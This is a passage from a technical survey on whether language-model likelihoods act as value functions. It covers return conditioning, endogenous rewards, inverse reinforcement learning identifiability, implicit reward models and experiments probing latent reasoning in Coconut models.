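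Conditioning on return can fail on long tasks even without randomness. In another example, high returns are so rare in the data that the number of attempts needed to learn the better first step grows roughly as 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about ten billion attempts. Methods such as Q-learning work with individual steps, so they need examples of each useful step but not of a whole successful attempt. Conditioning on return also can't, in general, join the good parts of different attempts, much as Wang and colleagues' path-finding models failed to join pieces of different training paths.

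The experiments gave similar results. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used recorded random walks to train a simulated point to reach a goal. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, the conditioning methods never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though not as well as the best value-based method. On standard robotics datasets, value-based methods usually did better, especially in mazes. Conditioning did well on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, but value-based methods recovered on the version with 5,000 expert demonstrations.

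None of those standard tasks had random results. Paster and colleagues tested some that did, including a gambling task in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A model asked for a return of 1 chooses the second action a third of the time, so its average return is −0.17. More data can't correct this, because the attempts that returned 1 include none of the second action's losses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem that asking for a high return favours actions with a high upper tail of possible returns, rather than a high average.

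Their solution, ESPER, groups attempts so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict chance events. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return instead of its own. In the earlier example, grouping attempts by first step would give every A attempt the label 0.5 and every B attempt the label 0.4, so asking for the highest return would select A. The scores below are average returns, on a scale where the best possible policy gets 1.

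| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on each attempt's return | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ESPER | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| CQL, a value-based method | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

ESPER beat the value-based method on two of the three tasks, so predicting actions can work well when outcomes are random. But ESPER first had to replace each attempt's return with an average, as Levine's correction also requires.

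### Recasting a grade as a probability

A defender of the value reading can reply that graded rewards change nothing essential, because any bounded reward can be rewritten as the probability of a binary event. The construction rescales rewards to run from 0 to 1 and supposes that each outcome with reward r leads to an event R = 1 with probability r. The expected reward of a step is then the probability of R = 1 after that step, which is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning* (Vlassis and Toussaint, 2009) uses this construction and credits it to earlier work, including *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997).

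The mathematics is correct, so value can always be a probability of success in this sense. But the training data must be sampled according to the same event, so the trainer has to keep each attempt with a probability equal to its reward, or give it an equivalent weight, as Vlassis and Toussaint do. In the example, this gives likelihoods of 0.56 and 0.44, the same as under reward weighting. Recovering the values still requires dividing each likelihood by mu and multiplying by the overall success rate. For A, this gives 0.56/0.5 × 0.45 ≈ 0.5.

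The choice of event also affects how steps are ranked. Levine's "optimal" is a binary event too, but its probability is 0.08 for A and 0.40 for B, which reverses their order. Only an event whose probability increases linearly with reward is sure to rank steps by expected reward.

Ordinary text doesn't come from such a process. Suppose people post a solution online only if it is flawless. A model trained on those posts has in effect learned from a threshold of 1, so it would give A, the better step, a likelihood of 0.

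## Whether every language model already contains a value function

In the cases so far, whether a likelihood could stand for a value depended on the task and the training data, but two recent papers make broader claims without those conditions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that ordinary next-token training leaves a general-purpose reward model inside any language model, and that a user can extract it from the logits without further training. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that every next-token model corresponds to a model that scores whole responses, and that a value function links the two.

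Both papers use soft value from control as inference, where step probabilities are a softmax of action values. Their central derivations are sound, but value is always defined relative to a reward, and neither derivation specifies which reward.

### Reading logits as action values

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The version that Li and colleagues use assumes a demonstrator who seeks reward but also gets a bonus for randomness. At a temperature of 1, the best policy for such a demonstrator is

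π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b),

where Q and V are soft values and the sum runs over all possible steps b. To recover Q from recorded steps, the method looks for the Q that makes this total as large as possible:

Σ [Q(s,a) − log Σ_b exp Q(s,b)].

The outer sum runs over the recorded steps. The expression in brackets is the log of a softmax probability, so the total is the log-likelihood of those steps under a softmax of Q. Next-token training maximizes the same total, with the model's logits in place of Q. The logits of a fully trained model therefore solve the inverse problem, and in that sense they are soft action values.

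The reward comes next. When steps have deterministic results, a soft action value is the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next state s', so

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') = log p(a|s) + V(s) − V(s').

Li and colleagues call this the *endogenous reward*. Over a complete response, each V that one step subtracts is added back by the following step. With the value after the last token set to 0, the total is

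log p(response | question) + V(question).

The second term is the same for every response to a given question, so the endogenous reward ranks those responses by their likelihood. Li and colleagues give the intuition that a response that is frequent in the training data gets a high likelihood, and therefore a high reward.

The proof is short because nothing in the total connects Q in one state with Q in the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and requires the values in neighbouring states to be consistent with it, whereas this proof starts with the values and defines the reward so that they are consistent.

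### Looking ahead through the chain rule

Blondel and colleagues start from *energy-based models*, which give each complete response a score R and a probability proportional to exp(R). Suppose a question has only three possible responses, each with two steps.

| Response | exp(R) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 4 | 0.4 |
| A, then D | 2 | 0.2 |
| B, then E | 4 | 0.4 |

A next-token model of the same responses must give A a probability of 0.6, because the two of the three responses that begin with A have 6 of the total weight of 10. The soft value of a state is the logarithm of the total weight of the responses still reachable from it, so it is ln 10 at the start, ln 6 after A and ln 4 after B. The likelihood of A is exp(ln 6 − ln 10), or 0.6.

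The general rule works backwards from the end of the response. The next-token score of a step is

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), with V(s') = log Σ_b exp q(s',b),

and the last step has no V term. Researchers in reinforcement learning know this as the soft Bellman equation. Blondel and colleagues derive it from the chain rule of probability, which states that the probability of a sequence is the product of its step probabilities. The rule can also run in reverse, because r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(s'), so each set of next-token scores matches exactly one set of step rewards. If a score belongs only to the complete response, all of it can go on the last step.

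Next-token probabilities therefore look ahead in a precise sense, since the 0.6 for A depends on everything that can follow A. Computing such a number directly from whole-response scores means summing over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of ten tokens, there are about 10^47 of them. A model trained on examples has to approximate the result without doing the sum.

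Blondel and colleagues also prove that next-token training and whole-response training have the same lowest possible loss. In experiments with models small enough for exact calculation, both kinds of training reached that minimum, and their loss curves were close throughout. They conclude that failures like those on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star graphs come from the difficulty of reaching the minimum rather than from the next-token objective. This conclusion agrees with Frydenlund's results. The proof assumes models flexible enough to fit any data perfectly, and ignores optimization and approximation errors. Blondel and colleagues point out that the next-token score must reflect both the present step and all possible futures, using only the text so far.

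Interpreting the sum as a value has two limits. First, as with imitated demonstrators, the sum measures how common the continuations are, whether or not they are correct.

The other is that the theorem also covers models that do no planning. A table that selects each word based only on the previous word assigns a probability to every sequence, so the theorem gives it a soft value function too, even though producing a word takes only one lookup. The correct probabilities for a given body of text reflect what can come later, but a model may or may not arrive at them by working through possible futures. On the goal's arm of a path-star graph, for example, copying and searching gave the same likelihoods.

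### One policy, any value function

A policy is compatible with every possible value function, provided that the reward is free to vary. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for policies that give every step some probability. Take any such policy π, and choose any number v(s) for each state. There is then exactly one reward for which π is the best policy and v is its soft value. With deterministic steps, no discounting of later rewards and a temperature of 1, that reward is

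r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − v(s').

Substituting this reward into the soft Bellman equation confirms the result. The soft action value r(s,a) + v(s') becomes log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the probabilities in a state add up to 1, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of these values is v(s), and their softmax is π. Cao and colleagues also treat discounting, random outcomes and tasks of fixed length, where v must equal the final reward at the end but can take any value everywhere else.

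Counting unknowns explains the result. With 100 states and four possible steps in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state, and these are the values.

In Tom's shortened puzzle, the model gave terpus a likelihood of 0.7 and dumpus, a dead end, a likelihood of 0.3. The table shows two ways to explain these likelihoods, both with a value of 0 at the start.

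| First step | Likelihood | Chosen value of next state | Reward for the step | Soft action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terpus | 0.7 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| dumpus | 0.3 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| terpus | 0.7 | −5 | 4.64 | −0.36 |
| dumpus | 0.3 | 5 | −6.20 | −1.20 |

In the second explanation, the dead end has a value 10 higher than the state on the correct path. The step rewards cancel this difference, so the likelihoods are the same.

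Every language model contains a value function in a trivial sense. If the reward for each step is its log-likelihood, the soft value is log Σₐ p(a|s) = log 1 = 0 in every state. This value function assigns the same value to a solved puzzle, a promising position and a dead end.

Li and colleagues compute V from a model's logits, but the training loss doesn't determine V. As with dead ends, softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits in a state, so adding 10 to each of them raises V by 10 but leaves the likelihoods and the loss the same. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they used a language model's logits as the starting point for learning action values. They note that the logits only need to be accurate relative to one another within a state, while the value of the state itself "can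 be arbitrarily inaccurate". The one-to-one map of Blondel and colleagues doesn't determine the constant either, because it connects rewards with logits, and many sets of logits give the same probabilities.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could recover the true reward even with complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, so they prove a guarantee about comparisons between responses instead. If the model's log-probability for every token is within ε of the demonstrator's, then for two responses of H tokens, the preference inferred from the endogenous reward differs from the true one by at most Hε/2 at a temperature of 1. For responses of 200 tokens and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is the largest difference possible.

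The guarantee also assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for the true reward. This means that the probability of each response is proportional to the exponential of that response's reward, so the more common of two responses is the better one. If weak chess players met this assumption, many of their blunders would be the best moves available, because Maia-2 often predicts a blunder as such a player's most likely move. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, any policy that gives every step some probability is soft-optimal for *some* reward, so the assumption can be tested only when someone names the reward, such as winning the game.

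### Fixing the reward beforehand

Suppose, then, that we name the reward before looking at the model. In a reasoning task the natural choice is a reward that comes only at the end. Every earlier step has a reward of 0, so the soft action value of a step equals the soft value of the next state, and the formula for the policy becomes

log p(a|s) = V(s') − V(s).

The log-likelihood of a step is now the change in soft value. Adding up these changes from the question onwards gives the value of every state the solver can reach, up to one unknown constant, the value of the question. If we also know the reward of one complete response, we can find the constant by subtracting the sum of the changes along that response from its reward.

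Unlike a chance of success, soft value can only fall or stay level as the solution proceeds, even when every step is correct, because a log-likelihood is never above 0. In the example with three responses, it falls from ln 10 to ln 6 after A, because choosing A rules out the response through B. The randomness bonus makes a state more valuable when it leaves more options open, and each step removes some of them.

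Fixing the reward also restricts what the data can look like. At the end of a response, V is the reward itself, so

log p(response) = R(response) − V(question).

If the reward is 0 for success and minus infinity for failure, all successful responses must be equally likely in the data, and failures must have probability 0. This is the counting case from the section on several correct paths. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a temperature T, failures can occur, but all successes must be equally likely, and each must be exp(1/T) times as likely as each failure.

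The value reading can now be false. Suppose a question has three correct solutions, which appear in the training data in proportions of 50%, 25% and 25%. These proportions rule out a binary final reward, because the first solution would need a reward ln 2 higher than the others. Tom's full puzzle also rules one out, because the detour through gerpus succeeds but never appears among the recorded solutions. Ordinary text would usually rule one out too, since some correct proofs of a theorem are far more popular than others.

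A known reference policy makes the condition less strict. Blondel and colleagues use the standard result that, when a penalty for moving away from a reference model replaces the randomness bonus, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to p_ref(response) · exp(R(response)). If the reward comes only at the end, the change in soft value is log p(a|s) − log p_ref(a|s), which can be positive. When success is binary, this is the method described earlier for recovering relative value from two distributions.

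The reference must come from a source other than the data it is meant to explain. Otherwise, we can set it equal to the model and give every response a reward of 0, which makes the soft value 0 everywhere, as in the trivial case. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty of this kind know both the reference, which is the starting model, and the reward. If a model reached the optimum of such training with a final reward and a penalty weight of 1, the log-ratio between its likelihoods and the starting model's, rather than its raw likelihoods, would be a change in soft value.

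Observing the same demonstrator under different conditions can also narrow down the reward. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount rates, can determine it up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the condition that is easier to check. They also prove that no number of demonstrators is enough if the demonstrator's choices don't affect some part of the state. In written reasoning, no step changes the question, so this method would still leave an unknown constant for each question. It would also need a second environment, but in ordinary text every step changes the state in the same way, by being added to the text so far.

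### How well likelihood works as a reward

A likelihood could be a useful guide to quality even if it isn't a value in any fixed sense. Li and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, a set of prompts with a better and a worse response to each. Their method picks the response with the higher endogenous reward under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They compared it with reward models trained on human preferences, the best of which was Skywork-Reward, and with a generative verifier, which scores an answer by the probability that the same Qwen model says "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

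| Method | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

This is a strong result for a method that needs no training, but the method's 0.1-point lead over Skywork-Reward comes entirely from chat. In math and code, where correctness is clearest, it was only slightly better than guessing. On the hardest pairs, it scored 49.4%, compared with 57.8% for the generative verifier.

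The benchmark compares complete responses to the same prompt, so all the V terms cancel. It tests whether more likely responses tend to be better, but not whether the logits contain any information about the value of a half-finished solution.

The ranking also depends heavily on the prompt. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the model instructions suited to one of four fields and had it rank responses from all four. It ranked 76.9% of academic pairs correctly with instructions for academic work, but only 30.4% of the same pairs with instructions for entertainment, well below chance. Li and colleagues present this as a strength because users can adjust the reward by changing the instructions. It also means that a model has no single endogenous reward for a given response, since the likelihoods change with the context.

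They then used the endogenous reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, with a frozen copy of the same model supplying the reward. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, mostly because of gains on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and AMC (42.3 to 49.4). In one example, the original model failed to solve the problem and ended up producing nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution.

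This training rewards a response's log-likelihood, so without a randomness bonus, the best policy always gives the single most likely response. With a bonus at a temperature of 1, the best policy is the original model, and training changes nothing. The gains therefore come from concentrating probability on responses that were already likely, which helps when the most likely answer is right more often than a random sample.

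Li and colleagues offer a different explanation. They prove that the original model falls short of the demonstrator by an amount at most proportional to H²ε, where H is again the length of the response, and that training on the endogenous reward lowers this upper bound to one proportional to Hε. A lower upper bound doesn't show that the trained model is better. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

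#### Correlations with task scores

Wulfmeier and colleagues measured how well rewards extracted from logits correlate with response quality across many prompts. They fine-tuned models on summarization, translation and grade-school mathematics, had them generate responses, and compared each response's total reward with its score on the task. After ordinary likelihood training, the rank correlations were effectively zero, between −0.05 and 0.04.

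They also trained models with inverse soft Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

λ · (V(s) + log p(a|s) − V(s'))² − log p(a|s),

leaving out discounting. The squared term is the endogenous reward of the step, so the penalty pushes the log-likelihood of each step towards the change in value, as in the case where reward comes only at the end. It supplies the connection between neighbouring states that the plain objective lacks. In the version they tested here, the penalty also applied to some of the model's own responses. The correlations rose to between 0.41 and 0.65 for summarization, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics.

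The near-zero correlations after likelihood training look much worse than Li and colleagues' results, but the two tests differ. Part of the gap may come from comparing responses to different prompts, which brings in V(question), a term that likelihood training leaves arbitrary. A value function's outputs have to be comparable across questions, since a 90% chance of success should mean the same thing for each.

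#### Why implicit reward models generalize worse

Training can also turn a likelihood into a reward directly. Developers often train reward models on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. An *explicit* reward model adds a small output layer that converts the language model's hidden state into a score. An *implicit* one uses the logarithm of the ratio of the response's likelihood under the trained model to its likelihood under a reference model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the same data, loss and starting models. Unlike the models in Li and colleagues' theorem, these models learn from preferences as well as text, so they should be better suited to serve as reward models.

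In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both were perfect on the wordings used in training. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the accuracy of the implicit models fell to about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models preferred the wrong paraphrase nearly every time.

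The paper traces this to competition between tokens for probability. An explicit model scores a response from its hidden state, and paraphrases have similar hidden states. An implicit model can raise a response's score only by making its tokens more likely, which takes probability away from other tokens that would fit in the same place, including synonyms.

The next table gives accuracies on larger datasets, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

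| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Math and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Math | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Math | Math in other wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Math | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Implicit models did worse when the wording changed but as well or better when the subject changed, so likelihood-based scores aren't always worse. Wording matters a good deal for reasoning steps, though, because two sentences that make the same logical move can have very different likelihoods even though they lead to positions of equal value.

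Razin and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that implicit models perform poorly because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to tell whether a list of nodes was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every node of a graph once and returns to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly better than the explicit ones, but could not generate a single correct cycle. A ratio of likelihoods can therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when every right answer has a tiny likelihood.

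#### The pull towards trivial text

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, studied log-likelihood as a reward for open-ended writing. They proved that, for any single step, the policy with the highest expected log-likelihood always picks the most likely token. In practice, they found that training on this reward pushed models towards formulaic, less varied text, a tendency they call *triviality bias*.

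As a test of whether the reward favours good writing, three large language models picked out the best-written sentences in 10,000 generated texts. The average log-likelihood per token was −1.11 for those sentences and −1.08 for the rest, so the reward was slightly lower for good writing. The highest-scoring sentences in each text included only 20.7% of the ones the models had picked.

The paper's correction uses a second distribution, from a model fine-tuned on good writing. It adds a bonus for tokens to which this model gives a higher probability than the general model it came from, and shrinks the bonus for tokens that are already near certain. With the correction, the best sentences scored higher than the rest (−0.80 against −0.93), but the share recovered rose only to 35.8%.

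After fine-tuning on good writing, further training on the uncorrected reward, plain log-likelihood, improved eight of nine writing scores, and the corrected reward improved all nine. When Wang, Hou and colleagues removed the log-likelihood and trained on the bonus alone, the score for long-form writing dropped to 76.2, below the 83.1 from fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. On mathematics, plain log-likelihood raised the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen model from 44.1 to 48.9, but it raised a Llama model's average only from 30.9 to 31.9.

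## What experiments show about the readout in latent reasoning models

Hao and colleagues described Coconut as dropping wrong paths under the guidance of implicit value functions. This is a claim about cause as well as about what a number means. If it is right, removing or altering the latent thoughts should change the answers. Several groups have since tested this and found that the answers of fine-tuned models barely change on ProsQA, the set of puzzles behind the original claim.

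### Answering without the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained their own Coconut models, starting from GPT-2 and the newer Llama-3.2-1B. They also trained models with CODI, a method that teaches a latent reasoning model to match a hidden state of a version that writes out its steps. Both kinds of model normally use six latent thoughts. They stopped the reasoning after zero to five thoughts, forced an answer, and recorded how much of the reasoning each model needed before its answer stopped changing.

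With GPT-2, Coconut needed none of its latent thoughts on ProsQA, since its answer after zero thoughts was already its final answer. A GPT-2 that wrote out its steps needed 97.7% of them on average. On grade-school arithmetic, Coconut needed 69.0% of its thoughts, which shows that the test can detect dependence where it exists.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, which holds no information about the individual problem. ProsQA accuracy stayed the same, while arithmetic accuracy fell by 26 points.

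These results don't explain Coconut's high score. In this replication it solved 98.0% of the puzzles, compared with 76.0% for a GPT-2 that answered immediately. But the second model wasn't trained on the recorded steps and made half as many passes through the data. For a fairer comparison, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer in three ways, depending on which markers followed the question.

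| Starting model | Answer at once | Written steps | Latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 94.2% | 88.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.8% |

Coconut no longer did better than answering immediately. Training on the recorded steps evidently helps a great deal, even when the model uses no steps at test time.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* reports a similar check on four fine-tuned models, comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers with and without latent thoughts. Without the latent thoughts, accuracy fell by at most 1.0 percentage point.

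Cui and colleagues corrupted the thoughts instead of removing them, by adding random noise roughly a hundred times as large as the vectors. The Llama version of Coconut kept its accuracy of 99.4%. The GPT-2 version started at 97.8%, and the paper gives its accuracy under noise as 89.0% in one table and 97.8% in another. Corrupting the last written reasoning token of an ordinary GPT-2 in the same way reduced its accuracy from 81.0% to zero.

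The model might still search the graph while it reads the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe note, but such a search would end before the first latent thought.

### The final answer as a third reading

Dilgren and Wiegreffe offer a different explanation for the concentrated probabilities that Hao and colleagues found across the test set. They argue that the top-ranked node is the model's final answer, and that the model settled on it early instead of exploring several paths.

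*The Illusion of Superposition?* measures the readout directly by passing the hidden state at each reasoning position through the model's output layer and comparing the probabilities of all the names in the puzzle. On five-step puzzles, the final answer had the highest probability at every position in fine-tuned Coconut. In a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next node had the highest probability until the last step, when the answer did. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuned Coconut finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it from thought to thought.

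A probability of this kind is neither a next-step likelihood nor a value. The table shows what each reading would give at the start of Tom's full puzzle, for a model that has worked everything out.

| Category | Next-step likelihood | Q* of stepping there | Probability of being the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| terpus | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dumpus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lempus | 0 | not an available step | 1 |
| scrompus | 0 | not an available step | 0 |

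Someone who mistook the last column for values would think terpus was worthless, although the recorded path goes through it. The likelihood and value readings agree only when the model is about to answer, because naming lempus is then both the next step and the only step that earns the reward.

However, the final-answer reading can't explain Hao and colleagues' original numbers. Their readout forced the model to start a new sentence and covered only the categories one arrow away after one thought, and two arrows away after two. ProsQA answers are at least three arrows away, so the readout didn't cover the answer in either case.

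The two methods therefore measure different things. Passing a thought through the output layer shows which word the vector most resembles, and in these models that word is the answer. Forcing a new sentence shows which step the model would write if it had to resume partway through a solution. Without forcing, the model may not write any more steps. Cui and colleagues found that when they gave Coconut trained on the standard schedule fewer thoughts than usual, it often skipped the steps it should still have written and went straight to the answer.

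### The same pattern without recurrence

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, used the original forced-sentence readout and added a control model. The control was trained with Coconut's curriculum, with the same stages and the same number of thought positions, but it received learned tokens that were the same for every puzzle instead of its own hidden state. If feeding hidden states back produces the search, the control shouldn't show signs of one.

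Like Coconut, it put more probability on nodes that can reach the target as the number of thoughts increased, and its probabilities became more concentrated. A GPT-2 trained only on written steps didn't show this pattern, so the curriculum is the likely source. The comparison covers the first four thoughts because few ProsQA graphs are deep enough to test more.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts altogether. These are the accuracies for the GPT-2 versions, in percent.

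| Model | ProsQA | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Control without recurrence | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

The version in the second row had the same mixed schedule as the model whose readout Hao and colleagues called a value function. It is the only version that lost more than a fraction of a point on ProsQA without its thoughts. Its readout also reversed the pattern, with high probability on correct nodes at first and less at greater depths. The evidence against the original claim is therefore a little weaker for the kind of model the claim was based on.

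The loss of 4.2 points may not measure the value of thinking, though, because a model whose training still includes stage 0 may write out its steps when the thoughts are missing. That would also explain why its arithmetic score rose to 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a model trained on written steps. In the Llama version, mixed-stage Coconut scored 99.8% on ProsQA with or without thoughts.

A model that does well without its thoughts might still use them when they are present. To test for this, Aswal and colleagues used *patching*, which copies part of one run into another. They ran a model on one problem and saved its internal states. They then ran it on a second problem with a different answer, replaced the states at chosen positions with the saved ones, and measured how far the output moved back towards that of the first run:

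recovery = 1 − (difference from first run after patching) / (difference before patching).

The difference is the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. If patching reduced it from 4 to 1, for example, the recovery would be 0.75.

On ProsQA, patching the thought positions recovered none of the original output in any of the GPT-2 models, including mixed-stage Coconut, while patching the question recovered most of it. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together produced the strongest recovery in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, even though the question still belonged to the other problem.

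The thoughts have some connection to the answer even on ProsQA. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Deleting those directions left accuracy unchanged, but amplifying them strongly changed many more answers than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the thoughts' influence is a matter of degree. Because the effect appeared only at high amplification, it is stronger evidence that the thoughts can affect ProsQA answers than that they normally do.

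### How parallel search could work

*Reasoning by Superposition* also gives a mathematical argument for search in latent thoughts. It proves that a two-layer transformer can follow all branches of a graph at once to decide which of two nodes is reachable. It needs at most as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps takes on the order of n² steps on a graph with n nodes.

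The construction works as follows. The first layer gathers the two ends of each arrow into one place. In the second layer, the current thought picks out arrows that start at nodes it already contains, then adds the nodes at their other ends. In Tom's shortened puzzle, the thoughts would grow like this:

| Thought | Nodes it contains | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom, terpus, dumpus | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
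| 2 | the same, plus brimpus and lorpus | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |
| 3 | the same, plus lempus | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |

The model then answers with whichever option the last thought contains. Such a mixture of candidates in one vector is called a *superposition*.

Dumpus is a dead end, but it has the same weight as terpus throughout. As with CoT2, the model can track several candidates without estimating how likely each is to succeed, so evidence of parallel search would not by itself support interpreting the weights as probabilities of success.

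Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist, especially when each puzzle comes with only one recorded solution. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in a simplified two-layer transformer. It tracks a number, μ, that measures how strongly the model responds to arrows leaving the nodes it has already reached. Each such arrow adds μ to the score of the node it points to.

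If μ is near zero, the arrows have almost no effect and the model's choice is close to random. If μ is large, the node with the most incoming arrows gets nearly all the probability. After softmax, a node with two such arrows is e^μ times as likely as a node with one, or 2.7 times for μ = 1 and 148 times for μ = 5. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, μ first rises during training with latent thoughts and then stays bounded. Several branches therefore keep comparable weights even though the training data contain only one of them.

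They attribute this to latent thoughts making the task easier to learn. A model that writes its steps must commit to one branch, so it needs to plan across the whole graph or backtrack, whereas one that can keep all the branches only needs to find the neighbours of nodes it has already reached.

The proof assumes that the first layer already works and that earlier thoughts are perfect, evenly weighted mixtures. The proof shows how a model could consider several candidates, but not how the model would rank them. An even mixture wouldn't produce the gap between "sterpus" (0.01) and "lempus" (0.33) in the original worked example, but training on recorded solutions could.

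### Models that need their thoughts

The experiments agree better with the theory for small models trained from scratch, which are the models it describes. *The Illusion of Superposition?* covers networks that learned a simplified ProsQA with no earlier language training. Given i thoughts, a network had to predict the i-th node of the solution. The intermediate thoughts assigned the most probability to the correct next node and a substantial share to its wrong neighbours. A two-layer network was 94.5% accurate with the thoughts and 13.8% accurate without them.

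The second figure is far below the 50% a model could get by guessing between the two options, so removing the thoughts did more than withhold information. It probably also put the network in a situation that never occurred in training. The low score shows that the network depends on having thoughts, but not how it uses the probabilities in them.

Width mattered more than depth. The next comparison kept the number of parameters at about 15 million while making the networks deeper and narrower.

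| Layers | Numbers per vector | Accuracy with thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The narrowest network gained almost nothing from its thoughts. This fits Gozeten and colleagues' finding that a vector must be large enough to represent all the candidates.

The paper suggests that ordinary pre-training makes superposition less likely because it trains the final layers to concentrate their output on one word. When the researchers fed evenly weighted mixtures of tokens to Pythia-1B, a language model with published training checkpoints, the output concentrated on a few words in the last layers. In a copy with random weights, the output stayed spread out. The concentration increased gradually over pre-training. But pre-training can't be the whole explanation, because small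 networks trained first on written solutions to the puzzles and then on latent thoughts still developed superposition.

#### Changing how Coconut trains

Cui and colleagues got a fine-tuned model to depend on its thoughts by changing Coconut's training in two ways. Each stage reused examples from earlier stages, with the share from stage i proportional to i + 1, so at stage 3, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of examples came from stages 0, 1, 2 and 3. The early stages also trained the model to predict only the next step, instead of all the remaining steps and the answer. The aim was to stop the model from learning to answer directly from the question.

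Neither change was enough alone. With both, adding noise to the thoughts cut ProsQA accuracy from 93.6% to 4.4%. A version of Coconut trained mainly on next steps therefore depends more on its thoughts than one also trained on the answer throughout.

Noise this large is a crude test, however. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested other replacements in a latent reasoning model for chess. Swapping every thought for one fixed vector, or for noise of normal size, didn't measurably change how often the model made legal moves. Replacing the thoughts with zeros reduced legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. To make legal moves, the model needed something other than zeros in those positions, but not information about the board. Cui and colleagues' model might likewise fail because the noise was so large. Giving it thoughts from a different puzzle would better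 test whether it uses their content.

#### Testing for breadth-first search

Cui and colleagues tested for breadth-first search on arithmetic, where GPT-2 Coconut relies on its latent thoughts. They first trained it while reusing earlier examples, which raised accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1% and let it continue in words after any number of thoughts. They then had it take one to five steps in latent thoughts and sampled 100 written completions. For comparison, they had a model write the same number of steps before sampling.

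| Steps before sampling | Different final answers | At least one correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 latent | 28.4 | 82.3% | 44.2% |
| 1 written | 9.3 | 62.2% | 44.1% |
| 3 latent | 21.8 | 75.7% | 40.0% |
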